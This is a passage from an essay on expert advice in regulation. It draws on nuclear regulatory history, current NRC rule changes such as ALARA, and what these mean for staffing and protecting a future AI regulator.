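Expert regulation can also go wrong if the experts are too close to industry, or if they treat decisions that belong to everyone as technical ones. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, examined this in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientists who advised American agencies on chemicals, food and drugs. She argued that such advisers have to do more than report facts. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to restrict a chemical, and that depends partly on whether a needless ban or a needless illness would be worse. Advisers who call the whole question scientific gain authority over that value judgment too.

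One of her cases was Alar, a chemical that apple growers sprayed on their fruit. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a ban because of a possible cancer risk. Its scientific advisory panel said the evidence was too weak, and the agency backed down. Four years later, after new studies and a public scare, the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food. By then senators were complaining about panel members' links to the chemical industry. The panel may have judged the early studies correctly, but the public had little reason to trust it.

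Jasanoff thought scientists' advice to agencies worked best when advisers and officials negotiated openly over where the science ended, and when the result satisfied both other scientists and the people affected. She did not conclude that agencies should do without scientists.

In *Chain Reaction* (1991), the historian Brian Balogh described how nuclear experts lost their authority. In the 1950s a small group of officials and scientists settled most questions about reactors among themselves. As the industry grew, it drew in ecologists, radiation biologists and engineers with other employers and priorities, and experts began to disagree in public. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, claimed that the AEC's radiation limits could allow thousands of extra cancer deaths a year. The AEC rejected their figures, but in 1971 it proposed design guidelines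 that would cut the radiation a plant could release to about a hundredth of the existing limit. In the hearings on emergency cooling that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own engineers testified that they doubted the cooling systems.

The public arguments among experts that Balogh describes made reactors safer, and the AEC would probably have moved more slowly if the same people had argued in private. Balogh's history is often read as a warning because public confidence in nuclear power fell during these arguments, but that damage came partly from the AEC's earlier habit of presenting a united front. A regulator that had published its experts' disagreements from the beginning would have had less authority to lose.

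AI policy already has this difficulty, whether or not nuclear engineers are involved. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop the missing measurement methods with the companies it measures. According to Stan, Khanna based his bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, to avoid depending on what executives wanted. That avoids one kind of capture, but the nonprofits are also a small group of specialists, and METR relies on developers for access to their models.

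Outside engineers would help because they don't need a job or a favour from an AI company. They could also bring the habits of their old industry, including too much trust in manufacturers. Committee members are less likely to share a blind spot if they come from several industries and some represent people who would bear the risk, as the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did.

### Pressure on nuclear regulators

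Safety engineers Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue in *Fission for Algorithms*, a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, that AI is straining the independence nuclear regulators have built up over decades. AI companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf believe governments are trying to close this gap by weakening the rules.

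Guerra and Khlaaf give several examples from 2025. In February the White House gave its budget office oversight of rules written by independent agencies, including the NRC. The order in May that shrank the ACRS also told the NRC to reconsider how it estimates radiation risk, and to consult the defence and energy departments about exposure limits. They call such departments and the AI companies "partial actors" because both want the reactors quickly. The Energy Department has also begun authorising test reactors that need no NRC licence.

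They object just as strongly to using language models to write licence applications, as Microsoft and the reactor company Westinghouse propose. They think a safety argument is worth writing mainly because the engineer has to understand the plant to write it, and they fear a result like the Nimrod's safety case, which the aircraft's crews barely knew existed even though people had written it. A model could still help an engineer find an old test report without causing the same problem, so the objection applies more to drafting than to searching.

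Their most unusual argument is that reactors built for data centres would be unfair to the people living near them. The public accepted some risk from reactors in return for electricity for homes, but these residents would take the risk without getting the power. The argument is less convincing where the reactor also feeds the public grid, or where the alternative is a gas plant that pollutes the same neighbourhood.

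Much of the dispute concerns two ideas. The first is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. The second is ALARA, a rule that companies must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA, McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*. The dose limits would stay the same.

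In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, Nieh denies that the proposal lowers safety standards. It would replace an "open-ended expectation" of further dose reductions with fixed steps that require a company to take more precautions as doses rise. He thinks this would help start-ups in particular, because they could find out how much shielding to design. Katy Huff, a nuclear engineer and former Energy Department official, agreed that the rule needed clarifying but told McDermott that she had expected the NRC to define "reasonable" without scrapping ALARA.

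One part of the proposal shows why experts can disagree about this in good faith. It would loosen the standard for a plant's radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year, calculated for an imaginary person living at the plant's boundary. Radiation specialists commonly assume about one fatal cancer for every 2,000 people who each receive 1,000 millirem. On that assumption, the person's added risk would rise from one in 200,000 a year to one in 80,000. No study could detect such a small effect, so the decision depends on how much caution the NRC thinks is worth paying for.

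The limit for workers is a more serious weakness in Nieh's case. American rules allow 5,000 millirem a year, while the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of 2,000. The NRC earlier saw no need to match the lower figure because workers' actual doses were already below it, partly thanks to ALARA. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that the United States might need to adopt the international limit if it drops ALARA.

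AI's demand for power has added urgency to an older campaign to change these rules. Engineers have argued about low doses since the 1950s, and Congress told the NRC to modernise its licensing in 2024. Some of the recent pressure has been crude. In May 2025 a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency told NRC leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the energy or defence departments had tested, according to three people who spoke to E&E News for *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear*. ProPublica reported that the administration had forced out career experts while rewriting thousands of pages of regulations. A year later Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had been the NRC's most outspoken defender in the Senate, said that the agency seemed to be on steadier footing (Portuondo (2026), in *Whitehouse says 'worst' may be behind nuclear agency*).

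An AI regulator would probably come under more pressure than the NRC, because it would oversee the companies whose growth the government most wants. It would also start with less protection. Sunstein thinks an independent agency would be best in principle, but that Congress probably can't create one after recent Supreme Court rulings. He suggests a president could publicly promise not to dismiss the regulator's members without cause, though no court could enforce that promise.

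Experts' weak protection is a reason to write their duties into law rather than to exclude experts. Because of the 1957 law, the ACRS still publishes reports on new reactors despite the recent cuts. A president who ignored a similar committee on AI would at least have to do so publicly. If experienced regulators are leaving the NRC, an AI agency could hire some of them.

### Resilience instead of prevention

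Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would look for expertise outside the nuclear, aerospace and biosecurity fields. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay of November 2026, they accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is slower. They therefore want governments to reform their institutions, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers.

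If they are right, an AI agency staffed mainly by reactor inspectors would monitor too few places. Governments would also need people who know how a hospital, a court or a water company works, and how to keep it running after an attack. Biosecurity specialists already do some of this when they screen DNA orders.

How much to rely on resilience depends on how bad a single failure at a developer could be. A town can recover from many small frauds and computer attacks and learn from each one. It can't recover from a pandemic in the same way, and resilience would then be the last barrier instead of the main one. Nuclear regulators have needed both prevention and resilience. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better-trained operators and an emergency plan for the ten miles around each plant. State and local officials wrote much of those plans because they knew the roads and hospitals.
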